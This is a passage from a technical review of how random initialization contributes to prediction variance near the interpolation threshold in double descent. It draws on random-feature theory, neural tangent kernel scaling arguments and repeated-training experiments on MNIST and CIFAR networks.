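Adlam and Pennington prove that without a ridge penalty, exactly two of these terms go to infinity at p = n. They are V_PX, the interaction of initialization with the training inputs, and V_PXε, the interaction of initialization, training inputs and label noise. V_P, V_X and V_Xε stay finite, so the interaction between inputs and label noise alone does not cause the peak. The bias also stays finite and never rises as p/n increases.

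V_PXε vanishes when the labels have no noise, but V_PX still goes to infinity. Label noise therefore makes the peak worse but is not necessary for it.

The interaction may be large because the small singular values, and the residuals they magnify, depend jointly on the first layer and the inputs. For a given training set, another seed produces a different weak direction and a large error that may have the opposite sign. These errors mostly cancel when averaged over seeds for a fixed training set, or over training sets for a fixed seed, so neither V_D nor V_P can be large.

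In Jacot and colleagues' Gaussian version of the model, the average prediction over seeds is the same for every p above the threshold. The variance of that average across training sets therefore cannot depend on p either, which explains why d'Ascoli and colleagues found a constant sampling variance above the threshold.

### The same mathematics under different names

Adlam and Pennington translate the ordered split into their own terms:

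| Term in d'Ascoli and colleagues | Equivalent in the symmetric split | At p = n |
|---|---|---|
| Noise variance | V_Xε + V_PXε | infinite, because of V_PXε |
| Initialization variance | V_P + V_PX | infinite, because of V_PX |
| Sampling variance | V_X | finite |
| Squared bias | squared bias | finite |

The two papers agree on the total variance, the bias and how fast the peak grows, and differ only in which source of randomness they attribute the variance to. d'Ascoli and colleagues average over first layers before they measure sampling variance, so all of V_PX counts as initialization variance. If they had averaged over inputs first, V_PX would have counted as sampling variance.

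Adlam and Pennington object to these names because averaging over many training sets removes the divergence of the "initialization variance", and averaging over many seeds removes the divergence of the "noise variance". They consider this undesirable for quantities meant to measure the effect of a single source. The objection is fair if the aim is to attribute the variance to individual sources. It matters less for measuring how much predictions vary in a particular experiment, because the experiment's design determines what is held fixed.

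### How large each term is

Lin and Dobriban (2020), in *What Causes the Test Error?*, independently reached similar conclusions with simpler formulas. Their main model is linear. The first layer projects the d-dimensional input onto p random perpendicular directions, with p no larger than d, and the second layer is trained as before. The seed therefore determines which part of the input the model can use.

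Setting the ridge penalty to zero in their formulas gives the size of every term. The following values are for inputs with four times as many dimensions as there are training examples (d = 4n), a target with variance 1 and label noise with variance 0.09:

| p/n | Squared bias | V_P | V_X | V_PX | V_Xε | V_PXε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 6.82 | 0.02 | 0.79 |
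| 1 | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.19 | infinite | 0.03 | infinite |
| 1.1 | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 7.09 | 0.03 | 0.87 |
| 1.5 | 0.56 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 1.15 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.03 | 0 |

Near the threshold, V_PX is about forty times as large as V_P or V_X. Even at half the threshold, it is the largest part of the variance. All the terms that involve the seed are zero in the last row, where p = d, because the projection then only rotates the input and every seed leads to the same predictions.

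Above the threshold, the terms that make up d'Ascoli and colleagues' initialization variance have a simple sum in this example:

V_P + V_PX = (1 − p/d) × n/(p − n)

The first factor is the share of the target's variance that the projection leaves out. The second is the amplification factor from linear regression with Gaussian features, in the limit of large n and p. At p = 1.1n, the projection omits 72.5% of the target's variance and the amplification factor is 10, so multiplying them gives 7.25 for the sum. The seed determines which part of the target is missing, and the fit amplifies that part as if it were label noise. In the limit of large n, p and d, these formulas also give the same total error as Belkin, Hsu and Xu's model with a random subset of features.

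Lin and Dobriban also compared different orders of averaging. In one of their examples, with a small ridge penalty, initialization was the dominant source over much of the range under the order that d'Ascoli and colleagues used, but swapping initialization and inputs made the inputs dominant. The interaction V_PX accounts for the difference. Lin and Dobriban call its size surprising and say they do not fully understand it.

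### One training set and many seeds

In a common experiment, a researcher keeps one training set and trains the same architecture with many seeds. The seed variance across those runs, averaged over possible training sets, is the second term in the first version of the law of total variance. In the random-feature model it equals

Seed variance = V_P + V_PX + V_PXε

Both terms that go to infinity appear here in full. Varying either the seed or the data alone is enough to reveal an interaction between them. In the invented example, training set A alone gives predictions of 12 and 2, depending on the seed.

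In the table above, the total variance at p = 1.1n is about 8.3. With the training set fixed, the average variance across seeds is about 8.1. With the seed fixed, the average variance across training sets is about 8.2. These two figures cannot be added because both include the interaction terms. A large seed variance near the threshold does not show that the choice of training data is unimportant, since redrawing the data with the seed fixed changes the predictions about as much.

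Label noise also contributes to seed variance, even though every run uses the same labels. Each seed fits the same noisy labels with different features, so the noise causes different errors on new inputs. V_PXε measures this contribution. The seed variance of a model trained on one fixed, noisy dataset is therefore larger than the initialization variance that d'Ascoli and colleagues calculate after averaging over the label noise. At p = 1.1n in the table, the seed variance is about 8.1 and the initialization variance is about 7.25.

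The seed variance for a given training set can be above or below the average. In the invented example, it is 25 for training set A and 9 for B, with an average of 17. By Jacot and colleagues' formula, the choice of training set changes only the overall scale of the seed variance above the threshold, so the variance rises toward the threshold in the same way for any training set.

### Assumptions behind the exact results

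The inputs in these models are mostly independent random numbers, unlike the pixels of a photograph. Lin and Dobriban ran simulations in which neighboring inputs were correlated. The interaction terms still dominated the variance at the threshold, but the largest was V_PX when the correlation between neighbors was 0.5, while V_Xε and V_PXε contributed most when it was 0.9. Since V_Xε does not involve the seed, the share of the variance seen across seeds can depend on the structure of the data.

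They also used real data to predict the temperature at which materials become superconducting from 81 measured features. For each setting, they combined 50 random training samples with 50 random projections, which gave 2,500 fitted models. With a projection to about a fifth of the input dimensions and fewer than 100 training examples, initialization alone explained little of the variance. The training sample alone and the remainder, which combines interactions and label noise, each explained a large part. As in the theory, the apparent importance of the initialization and the training sample changed with the order of averaging.

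When inputs vary more in some directions than in others, the seed can still matter far from the threshold, even after seed variance has fallen from its peak. Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024), in *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression*, extend the fine-grained split to such inputs. They find a regime in which variance from the random features limits performance even though the model has more parameters than training examples. In this regime, adding data helps less than it would in an infinitely large model, and this can begin long before the number of examples n reaches the number of parameters p.

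Squared error is another restriction, since most classifiers train with a different loss. Loureiro and colleagues prove results for any convex loss, including the logistic loss, a standard choice for two-class problems. They split the test error into the error of an average over infinitely many first layers and the extra error due to fluctuations between first layers. For logistic regression with a very small ridge penalty, the fluctuation part again caused the double descent and had a kink at the interpolation threshold. They also calculated that two models with the same training data but different first layers predict different classes less often as the models become more overparameterized. The seed's role in the peak is thus not limited to squared error, although d'Ascoli and colleagues note that the peak has a different mathematical form in classification.

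None of these calculations includes mini-batch noise. The second layer is the exact solution of an optimization problem, so two runs with the same first layer and data always produce the same predictor. In ordinary training, the seed also changes the order of the data, and d'Ascoli and colleagues caution that the resulting noise can play an important role outside lazy training.

The most serious limitation of random-feature models is that their first layer is frozen. *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) analyzes ridge regression on features that have begun to adapt to the data. In that model, adaptation reduces the bias but makes the predictor more sensitive to the particular training set.

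d'Ascoli and colleagues tested the assumption on five-layer networks with all weights trained. The task was to sort CIFAR-10 images into two groups, using a ten-number summary of each image, and a scaling factor controlled how far the weights moved during training. The theory predicts that after averaging over many seeds, the error should stay level beyond the threshold. When the weights barely moved, the averaged prediction of 20 networks behaved roughly this way, with the threshold at about 30 units per layer. When the weights could move further, the averaged error dipped near the threshold and then rose as the networks grew, which the random-feature model does not predict. d'Ascoli and colleagues suggest that feature learning may be the reason.

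## Scaling theory for trained networks: the jamming transition and fluctuations that shrink with width

The exact results above depend on a frozen first layer. For networks that train every layer, a group of physicists used scaling arguments, which estimate how fast a quantity grows or shrinks with network size without calculating it exactly. They described the threshold using the physics of packed particles, then estimated how much the trained function depends on the initial weights, both near the threshold and far above it.

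### Fitting examples as packing particles

Soft balls that repel each other only when they overlap can be packed into a box at different densities. At low density, the balls push each other apart until none overlap, and the energy is zero. Above a critical density, they get stuck with some overlaps remaining, so the energy stays positive and the packing becomes rigid. Physicists call this change the jamming transition.

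Spigler, Geiger and colleagues (2019), in *A jamming transition from under- to over-parametrization affects generalization in deep learning*, find the same kind of transition in networks that sort inputs into two classes, labeled +1 and −1. The sign of the output f(x) gives the predicted class. Training minimizes the quadratic hinge loss, which is the average over the training examples of

½ max(0, 1 − y f(x))²

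An example adds nothing to this loss once its output has the correct sign and a size of at least 1 (the margin), just as two balls add no energy once they stop overlapping. Each example is therefore a constraint, and the weights correspond to the positions of the balls. With too many examples per parameter, training gets stuck at a positive loss. The jamming transition is the interpolation threshold, and p* is the number of parameters at which it occurs.

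Counting constraints gives an upper limit on p*. Suppose training has stopped at a minimum with positive loss, where m examples still violate their constraints. These examples make the loss curve upward in at most m directions of weight space. The curvature of the network function also contributes downward curvature in some fraction C of the p directions. The loss cannot curve downward in any direction at a minimum, so m must be at least Cp. Since m cannot exceed n, a network with more than n/C parameters has no such minimum, and p* is at most n/C. For networks with the ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero, C is about one half. Kinks in the function stabilize nearly another quarter of the directions, which raises the limit to about 4n.

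This reasoning assumes that C stays above zero as networks grow, which Spigler and colleagues conjecture from measurements. The actual threshold can lie far below the limit. With random labels, p* grew in proportion to n, and network depth and the choice between hinge and cross-entropy loss had little effect on it. To tell odd from even MNIST digits, the networks needed far fewer parameters, and p* grew more slowly than n. The rule p = n from linear regression therefore does not hold for these networks.

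The test error still peaked at the threshold. Spigler and colleagues trained networks with five hidden layers on MNIST subsets of three sizes. The peaks fell at different values of p, but dividing p by the measured p* for each subset lined them up.

For a finite training set, p* also varies a little with the initial weights. Two networks of the same size, trained on the same data, can therefore fall on opposite sides of the threshold, so that one reaches zero loss and the other gets stuck at a positive loss. Spigler and colleagues expect this variation to become negligible relative to p* for large networks and datasets.

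### How initialization affects what a wide network learns

Geiger, Jacot and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling description of generalization with number of parameters in deep learning*, explain the variation between seeds above the threshold through the neural tangent kernel. For two inputs x and x′, the kernel is

Θ(x, x′) = Σ (∂f(x)/∂wₖ) (∂f(x′)/∂wₖ)

where the sum runs over all p parameters. It measures how much a training step that changes the output for x′ also changes the output for x. If the kernel is large for two pictures of a seven, fitting one picture strongly affects the prediction for the other. Under gradient descent with very small steps, each prediction changes at a rate given by a sum over the training examples, in which every example's current error counts in proportion to its kernel value.

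Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler showed in 2018 that in an infinitely wide network the kernel is the same for every seed and does not change during training. In a network of finite width, each seed gives a slightly different kernel. Suppose every hidden layer has h units. The kernel behaves like an average of h random contributions, one per unit, and such an average typically misses its expected value by an amount proportional to 1/√h. At fixed depth, most of the weights connect one layer of h units to the next, so p grows like h². The kernel's random part therefore shrinks as

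h^(−1/2) ∝ p^(−1/4)

Training changes the kernel too, but only by an amount proportional to p^(−1/2), which is much smaller in a wide network.

For squared loss, Geiger and colleagues write the fully trained function as

f(x) ≈ f₀(x) − θₓᵀΘ⁻¹f₀ + θₓᵀΘ⁻¹y

Here f₀(x) is the untrained network's output for x, and f₀ alone is the vector of its outputs on the training inputs. Θ is the matrix of kernel values between training inputs, and θₓ is the vector of kernel values between x and each training input. The two terms with f₀ are what remains of the starting function, and they nearly cancel when there are many training examples. The term with y fits the labels. Because it depends on the kernel, a random change of order p^(−1/4) in the kernel changes the prediction by an amount of similar order.

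Seed variance is the square of this, so it falls as p^(−1/2). Halving it takes four times as many parameters, or twice the width. In the random-feature model, the initialization variance fell as 1/p, where p is the number of hidden units, so in both cases the variance is inversely proportional to the width.

The part of the starting function that remains after training does not shrink with width, but Geiger and colleagues neglect it because their training set is large. Removing the untrained output from the model did not qualitatively change their results. The formula does not apply exactly to hinge loss, which lets a trained output take any value beyond the margin, so they assume that the same scaling holds. They use a separate argument about decision boundaries to predict that the extra classification error due to initialization also falls as p^(−1/2).

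### Why the function grows near the threshold

The formula for squared loss requires inverting the kernel matrix, which is impossible when there are fewer parameters (p) than examples (n). Near p = n, the matrix has very small eigenvalues, and dividing by them produces the least-squares peak. With hinge loss, the threshold is not at p = n, and Geiger and colleagues explain the peak in terms of the margin.

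Suppose the typical size of the network's output is fixed at 1. A larger margin is then harder to achieve and requires more parameters. If the required number rises smoothly from p* at zero margin, then for a small margin m it is about p* + Bm, where B is a constant. A network with p parameters, slightly more than p*, can reach a margin of only (p − p*)/B. But the loss demands a margin of 1. The network can meet this demand by multiplying its whole output by B/(p − p*), so

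size of the function ∝ 1/(p − p*)

Suppose, for illustration, that p* is 10,000 and B is 5,000. A network with 10,500 parameters reaches a margin of 0.1 at unit size, so its output has to grow tenfold. With 10,050 parameters the margin is only 0.01, and the output has to grow a hundredfold. Below the threshold, rescaling does not help because some examples are still on the wrong side. The argument therefore covers only the descent from the peak, not the rise toward it.

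The squared size grows as 1/(p − p*)², faster than the variance in linear regression, which grows as 1/(p − n). Halving the distance to the threshold quadruples the squared size but only doubles the least-squares variance. This growth alone doesn't show that seed variance grows, because seed variance would be zero if every seed led to the same large function. Measurements are needed to determine whether the differences between seeds also grow.

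### Twenty initializations at each size

Geiger and colleagues tested the theory on networks with five hidden layers. The task was again to tell odd from even digits, using 10,000 MNIST images, each reduced to its ten principal components (the ten combinations of pixels that vary most across images). At each size, they trained 20 networks with different initial weights for up to two million steps. Every step used the whole training set rather than random batches, so the runs differed only in their initial weights.

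The variance of the output across the 20 networks peaked at the threshold and then decayed as the networks grew. This directly measures seed variance in networks with all weights trained. Geiger, Petrini and Wyart (2020), in *A Phase Diagram for Deep Learning*, describe the results as consistent with the typical fluctuation decaying as p^(−1/4) and the variance growing as 1/(p − p*)² near the threshold. The average squared size of the function also followed the predicted 1/(p − p*)².

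The existence and location of the peak are clearer than the exact exponents. Geiger and colleagues adjusted p* to get straight lines in the plot of the function's size. When they let the exponent vary in fits of related quantities, the extra test error due to initialization fell as p^(−0.42) instead of the predicted p^(−0.5). They attribute such gaps partly to corrections that are still large at the network sizes they could train.

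### Finite training time and cross-entropy loss

The peak would become infinite only with unlimited training. Near the threshold, the output has to grow very large before the loss reaches zero, so stopping earlier leaves it smaller. Geiger and colleagues measured the function's size after different training times and found that the peak became sharper as training continued. The apparent threshold also moved, because more networks reached zero loss with extra time, but it approached a fixed value.

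*Broken Ergodicity and the Violation of the Fluctuation–Dissipation Theorem Lead to Generalization* (Li and Goldenfeld, 2026) calculates this slowdown exactly for linear regression in the limit of large n and p. The time to converge grows as 1/(1 − p/n)², so a model 1% away from the threshold needs about 100 times as long as one 10% away. At p = n, the test error keeps growing in proportion to the square root of the training time. This agrees with Liu and Flanigan's observation that a missing peak returned after ten times more training.

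In Li and Goldenfeld's model, with very small steps and no ridge penalty, training on mini-batches (random subsets of the data) slows convergence but doesn't change the final error. For hinge-loss networks, however, Geiger, Petrini and Wyart argue that mini-batch noise, early stopping or a weight penalty each make the infinite peak finite.

Cross-entropy loss never reaches zero, because making a correct output larger always lowers it further. Geiger and colleagues therefore expect that if training never ends, the function's size becomes infinite for every p above p*, not only at the threshold. But this growth is logarithmic in time, so in practice they expect a blurred peak near p*. This fits the results for Cheng and Spiegel's networks, which used cross-entropy and were most confidently wrong near the threshold.

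### Which steps are proved

Geiger and colleagues state that their scaling arguments are not mathematical proofs. In their review, Geiger, Petrini and Wyart report that later work has proved some of the steps.

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| At infinite width, all seeds have the same constant kernel | Proved |
| The kernel's random part at initialization shrinks as p^(−1/4) | Scaling argument in 2019, later confirmed analytically |
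| The learned function varies between seeds as p^(−1/4), with squared loss | Derived from the kernel's scaling, for very wide networks |
| The same, with hinge loss | Assumed, and consistent with measurements |
| The same, when the features change during training | Proved for one hidden layer, observed in deeper networks |
| The function's size grows as 1/(p − p*) | Scaling argument; its main assumption is known to hold for the perceptron, a network without hidden layers |
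| Seed variance peaks at p* | Measured; the theory explains it only by scaling arguments |

### Near the threshold, networks learn features

The kernel argument describes lazy training, in which the features barely change. Geiger, Petrini and Wyart point out that a hinge-loss network near its threshold cannot train lazily, because its output has to become very large. The weights must therefore move far from their initial values, which changes the features. A frozen-feature model can explain why a peak is possible, but it omits these feature changes at the peak.

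The scaling with width is the same in both regimes. In a network with one hidden layer, the h initial units are a random sample from the distribution of possible units, and the sample differs from that distribution by an amount proportional to 1/√h. This difference carries over to the learned function even if every unit changes during training, which again gives p^(−1/4).

Geiger, Petrini and Wyart also varied the scale of the untrained output, which controls how much the features change during training. They trained networks with two hidden layers on 5,000 images from MNIST or CIFAR-10, reduced to a few principal components. Test error peaked at the threshold for all three scales they compared, which covered both lazy training and feature learning.

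### A solvable network that learns its features

*High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks* goes further toward an exact theory of feature learning. It analyzes the training of the first layer in a two-layer network that squares the input to each hidden unit. The labels come from a teacher network of the same type, with random noise added. The width grows in proportion to the input dimension d, and the number of examples grows as d².

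In this limit, the paper derives equations for the threshold, the largest number of examples whose noisy labels the network can fit exactly. The threshold depends on the widths of both networks and the amount of label noise. As the number of examples increases, the test error peaks at the threshold when the noise is strong and the ridge penalty is small. With weak noise, the calculated curves showed no double descent. The derivation uses non-rigorous methods from physics and replaces the inputs' quadratic features with Gaussian ones, but simulations of gradient descent closely matched the equations.

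These results concern only test error, and the simulations average over initializations, teachers and datasets together, so they do not isolate seed variance. The analysis also shows that training a sufficiently wide network with a ridge penalty reaches the global minimum of the penalized loss. If only one function attains that minimum, every seed leads to the same predictions, and the peak must come from the data and the label noise. A peak in test error therefore does not establish a peak in seed variance, even in a network that learns features.

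### Memory of the starting weights

Li and Goldenfeld describe the threshold as a point where training stops being ergodic. An ergodic system eventually loses all trace of its starting state. Below the threshold, linear regression does so, but above it some memory of the initial weights is permanent. Their formula for the final test error above the threshold is

(1 − n/p) × (V₀ + r) + D × p/(p − n)

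where V₀ is the mean square of the initial weights, r is the mean square of the true weights, and D is the variance of the label noise. The part of this error that comes from the seed is V₀ × (1 − n/p), the same contribution of the starting point as in the least-squares analysis, so the peak comes from the label-noise term.

Li and Goldenfeld argue that memory of the initial weights helps large models generalize, because it confines training to a limited set of directions and so reduces how much noise the model fits. Their formula supports this only in part, since error falls beyond the peak as the noise term shrinks, but random initial weights always add to the error, and add more as p grows. They suggest that the same critical behavior may hold for other architectures and propose testing this in random-feature models, but their calculation covers only linear regression, in which the features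 never change.

### Variance without a threshold

Feature learning can also increase a network's variance in ways unrelated to interpolation. Demir and Doğan (2026), in *Decomposing SGD Dynamics in Neural Networks*, study two-layer networks trained on a new example at every step. Since no example repeats, there is no fixed training set to interpolate and no interpolation threshold. The labels depend on only a few directions in the input.

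Training nevertheless gives many hidden units a shared sensitivity to the irrelevant directions. In one simulation, the strongest shared pattern had a size of 63.3, compared with an upper limit of about 4 for random initial weights. This size varied little across five seeds, with a standard deviation of 1.6. Demir and Doğan use "variance inflation" to mean the resulting variation in one trained network's output as the irrelevant part of the input changes. This variation can raise test error, but their analysis does not measure how much predictions differ between seeds.

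They also ran simulations in which the irrelevant part of each unit's weights kept its initial direction, and test error fell below that of ordinary training. They note that this restriction also stopped those weights from growing, so the improvement may not come only from removing the shared pattern.

### What is missing for deep networks

Cheng and Spiegel derive a bound on test loss that applies to both simple models and deep networks. One of its four terms is the gap in loss between a single fitted model and a Bayesian average, which weights every parameter setting by its prior plausibility and its fit to the data. They consider this gap a major contributor to the peak. The gap is related to seed variance because both reflect disagreement among models that fit the same data, but a Bayesian average is not an average over training runs. The bound is not tight, so it cannot predict the height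 of the peak.

*Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* calls a full theory for deep nonlinear networks elusive but still considers the comparison with phase transitions useful. It also points to recent proofs about when fitting noisy labels is harmless, which depends on the number of examples and the signal-to-noise ratio. No theory yet gives the location and height of the peak for a deep network, and the evidence that variance across seeds peaks there still comes from training the same network many times.

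## Experiments that train the same network many times

Repeated training measures seed variance directly, without assuming frozen features or random inputs. The experiments consistently show that predictions vary less between seeds as networks grow very wide. The evidence for a peak in seed variance near the interpolation threshold is less clear, because few experiments combine fixed training data, direct comparison of predictions and enough widths near the threshold.

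### From repeated runs to a variance

To measure seed variance, a researcher fixes the training set, trains the same architecture with K different seeds, and records each network's output on the same test inputs. For one test input x, the estimate is

Seed variance at x = Σ (gₖ(x) − ḡ(x))² / (K − 1)

where gₖ(x) is the output of run k and ḡ(x) is the mean over the K runs. If three seeds give "cat" probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the mean is 0.6 and the estimate is (0.09 + 0 + 0.09)/2 = 0.09. A classifier has one such term per class, and their sum is the variance for that input. The researcher then averages over test inputs, and finally over several training sets, because the result for a single training set may not be typical.

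Training with only a few seeds gives a rough estimate of the variance across seeds. If the outputs follow a normal distribution, the typical relative error of the estimate from K seeds at one test input is √(2/(K − 1)), which is 100% with three seeds, 47% with ten and 32% with twenty. Averaging over thousands of test inputs reduces the error, but by less than if the estimates at different inputs were independent, because the same K networks produce all the outputs.

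To estimate sampling variance, the researcher then averages the predictions over seeds for each training set and measures how much these averages differ between training sets. With K seeds, the variance of the averages still includes 1/K of the seed variance. This excess matters most near the threshold. In the table for Lin and Dobriban's model, the seed variance at p = 1.1n is about 8.1, while the true sampling variance is about 0.22. Using ten seeds would add 0.81 to the estimate, making it almost five times the true value unless the researcher subtracts the excess.

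The training sets can be drawn by bootstrap, which samples n examples with replacement from the original n. Each bootstrap set omits about 37% of the original examples and repeats others. The repeats add no new equations, so the threshold lies at a smaller network than it would with n distinct examples. The data can instead be divided into separate parts, which gives independent but smaller training sets.

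### Variance that falls with width

Neal, Mittal and colleagues (2018), in *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks*, used the bootstrap to test the 1992 claim by Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat that a network's bias falls and its variance rises as it gains hidden units. The 1992 measurements did not fully support this claim. In the experiment on handwritten digits, variance fell over roughly the last two thirds of the range of hidden units, as Neal points out in *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019). Geman and colleagues attributed the fall to incomplete convergence and early stopping.

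Neal and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer on MNIST, a subset of 100 MNIST images, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers), and noisy samples from a sine curve. They used no weight decay, dropout or data augmentation, and generally kept training long after the networks fitted every training example. To estimate the total variance, they trained 50 networks at each width, with a different bootstrap set for each network. To separate the variance due to the training set from the variance due to the seed, they trained 100 networks at each width, one for every combination of 10 training sets and 10 seeds.

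Both bias and total variance fell as the networks became wider. The variance due to optimization (the seed variance described above, including its interaction with the data) was substantial in small networks, but fell steadily with width once the networks had more than enough parameters to fit the data. Sampling variance rose slowly and then leveled off, so it made up most of the variance in the widest networks. D'Ascoli and colleagues later derived the same pattern for random features above the threshold.

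On the sine-curve task with 80 training examples, Neal and colleagues plotted 100 learned functions at each of twelve widths between 5 and 10,000 hidden units. The functions differ widely at width 15, are much more alike at 1,000, and are closer still at 10,000. The spread probably reflects differences in both training set and seed, since 10 training sets with 10 seeds each would make 100 networks.

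Neal and colleagues also tested whether the fall in variance with width depends on the training method. Variance still fell when they repeated the 100-image experiment with the full training set at every step, so mini-batch noise is not necessary for the trend. It also fell with LBFGS, an optimizer that uses estimates of the loss's curvature. The learning rate mattered more. With the same rate at every width, variance on the 100 images followed a U-shaped curve, and it fell steadily only after they tuned the rate separately for each width. They attribute the U shape to the fixed rate suiting some widths better than others.

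These checks apply to wide networks more than to the threshold. With 100 images and ten classes, a network must satisfy 1,000 equations. A network with one hidden unit has 805 parameters and one with two units has 1,600, so by the rough count almost every width lies beyond the threshold.

Neal and colleagues also prove that the variance from initialization is at most proportional to L²/p, where L limits how quickly the prediction changes with the weights that training does not change. The proof assumes that training finds the same values for the weights that matter from any starting point. This assumption rules out poor local minima and seed-dependent features, so the bound cannot explain why small networks or networks near the threshold vary more.

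*The Onset of Variance-Limited Behavior for Networks* (2022) varied the amount of data as well as the width, and combined 20 training sets with 20 initializations to train 400 networks in each setting. It reports that with enough training data, variance due to initialization limited how well networks of a given width performed. With that much data, averaging 20 networks substantially reduced the error, both for networks that trained lazily and for those that learned features. A network that is wide enough to give consistent results across initializations on a small dataset may therefore need to be wider on a larger one.

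### Variance that rises and then falls

In *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2020) found that variance rose and then fell as width increased, whereas Neal and colleagues had emphasized a decline. They split the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images into two halves, trained a ResNet34 on each half, and compared the outputs on the same test images. They did this for three random splits, which gave six networks at each width, and varied the width from one-eighth to four times the standard.

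As network width increased, variance rose and then fell, while bias fell throughout. The same patterns appeared with other architectures, with cross-entropy loss, and on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-100. In most of these experiments bias was much larger than variance, so test error fell as the network grew. Random label errors raised the variance enough for its rise and fall to appear in the test error as double descent. A study that reports only test error can therefore miss a rise and fall in variance.

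The two networks in each comparison come from separate runs on different images, so their disagreement includes sampling variance, seed variance and the interaction between them. The measurement therefore cannot show how much two networks trained on the same 25,000 images with different seeds would disagree. To check its precision, Yang and colleagues repeated the measurement on two separate parts of the data. Averaged over widths, the two variance estimates differed by about 3%.

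A hump in variance also need not be at the interpolation threshold. Yang and colleagues analyze a linear network with a random first layer, d-dimensional inputs, noiseless labels and far more training examples than input dimensions. With a vanishing ridge penalty and p no larger than d, its variance is

(p/d) × (1 − p/d)

This variance is largest, at 0.25, when p = d/2. With so much data, it comes entirely from the seed and not from the choice of training set. As in Lin and Dobriban's model, the seed determines which p directions of the input the network can use. With very few directions, every network predicts values close to zero, and with all d directions, every network learns the same function. The variance peaks between these extremes, even though no small singular value magnifies any error. This variance corresponds to the V_P term in that model, not to the interaction terms that peak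 at p = n.

*An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) reports that variance in larger image networks, Wide-ResNets, peaked at a width of 32 on CIFAR-10 and 64 on CIFAR-100. Both peaks were slightly below the width at which the networks interpolated. That is close enough to suggest a connection with the threshold, but these curves do not separate the seed's contribution to variance from other sources either.

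Width and depth had different effects. Neal and colleagues found that, at fixed width, variance rose with the number of layers. With a carefully chosen initialization the rise was slow, and test error grew by only about 0.1 percentage points between 25 and 200 layers. Yang and colleagues also measured higher variance in deeper ResNets, along with lower bias. The evidence that larger networks are more consistent therefore comes from widening them, and deepening them may not have the same effect.

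### Poor local minima as a rival explanation

Small networks can also be sensitive to the seed, independently of amplification, because the training loss has many local minima, where no small change to the weights reduces the loss but a larger one would. Belkin and colleagues note that below the threshold, gradient descent is highly sensitive to initialization and may find only such minima. A larger network can then end with a higher training loss than a smaller one. The resulting variation in training and test error can hide the double descent curve.

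To address this, they trained the networks in order of size. After training a network with H₁ hidden units, they copied its weights into a larger network with H₂ units, set the additional weights to small random values, and trained again. The larger network started from roughly the smaller one's solution, so the training loss kept falling as units were added.

Starting each network from the previous one's trained weights makes the left side of the curve smoother, but it also changes what the curve measures. Neighboring points no longer come from independent initializations, and networks late in the sequence benefit from all the earlier training. Above the threshold, Belkin and colleagues returned to fresh random weights and changed the learning-rate schedule and stopping rule. They made these changes at the same network size where the peak appeared.

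The peak also appeared in the noisier control run, which used fresh random weights at every size, so copying the weights did not create it. In that run, the training loss no longer fell steadily with size, which is what the local-minima explanation predicts. Neither version of the experiment measured how much the five networks at each size differed in their predictions.

### Telling the two causes apart

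Comparing test scores is not enough, because both causes can make them vary. The following observations are more informative:

| Observation | If runs stop in poor local minima | If the threshold amplifies differences |
|---|---|---|
| Final training loss | Differs between seeds | Nearly the same for every seed |
| Predictions on training inputs | Differ between seeds | Agree once the networks interpolate |
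| Longer training or a better optimizer | Tends to reduce seed variance | Can increase it |
| Much smaller networks | Seed variance can stay high | Seed variance is lower |
| More label noise | No particular shift expected | Peak grows and moves to larger networks |

The second row is especially useful because two networks that fit all their training data with squared error must agree on the training inputs. Any disagreement on new inputs therefore comes from how they extend that fit beyond the training data. The first row is less decisive below the threshold, where two networks can reach the same positive loss with different functions.

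Random-feature models show that amplification alone can produce a peak. The loss is convex in their second-layer weights, so it has no inferior local minima, yet seed variance still peaks at p = n. Liu and Flanigan's experiments suggest the same for test error, since the peak grew when they trained for longer. For networks with all weights trained, the best evidence is the peak in output variance that Geiger and colleagues measured across 20 initializations. Both causes may contribute even there, because at sizes very close to the threshold some seeds reach zero loss and others get stuck.

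The two causes therefore probably act together, with local minima adding variation to the left of the threshold and amplification producing the peak. A study could estimate how much each contributes by recording the training loss and the predictions on training and test inputs for every seed.

### Whether the experiments included the peak

Neal writes that several of the variance plots he and his colleagues made seem to show the peak, although they were not looking for it and finding it can require closely spaced model sizes. Yang and colleagues also see a rise and fall in the same plots.

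The sine-curve experiment had the best-spaced widths around the threshold. A network with one input, H hidden units and one output has 3H + 1 parameters. If the threshold is roughly where parameters equal training examples, 80 examples put it at about 26 units. If bootstrap sets left only about 51 distinct examples, it would be nearer 17. Neal and colleagues tested widths of 15, 17, 20, 22, 25 and 35, a range that includes both estimates.

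On easy image tasks, the interpolation threshold can lie near the small end of the range of network sizes. *Penalizing Localized Dirichlet Energies in Low Rank Tensor Products* (2026) trained networks with 2 to 10,000 hidden units on MNIST. Ten or fewer units were enough to fit every training set, and only the second descent appeared. In *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026), MNIST networks interpolated 10,000 images with about 2.8 parameters per image, and accuracy kept improving as the networks grew. Convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 showed a peak in test error near the threshold. The paper attributes this peak to high variance and repeated its runs over several seeds, but it reports accuracies rather than variance.

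Two experiments from late 2026 sample the critical range more closely. *Escaping Parameter Space* (2026) describes ResNet18 networks at 16 widths, with half-steps between two and five times the base width, and three levels of label noise. One part of the test error peaked near the threshold. This part measures the disagreement between a network's own classifications and those of a separate decoder applied to its internal features. It therefore compares two classifications from the same network, not networks trained from different seeds. With three seeds per setting, any estimate of seed variance would be rough.

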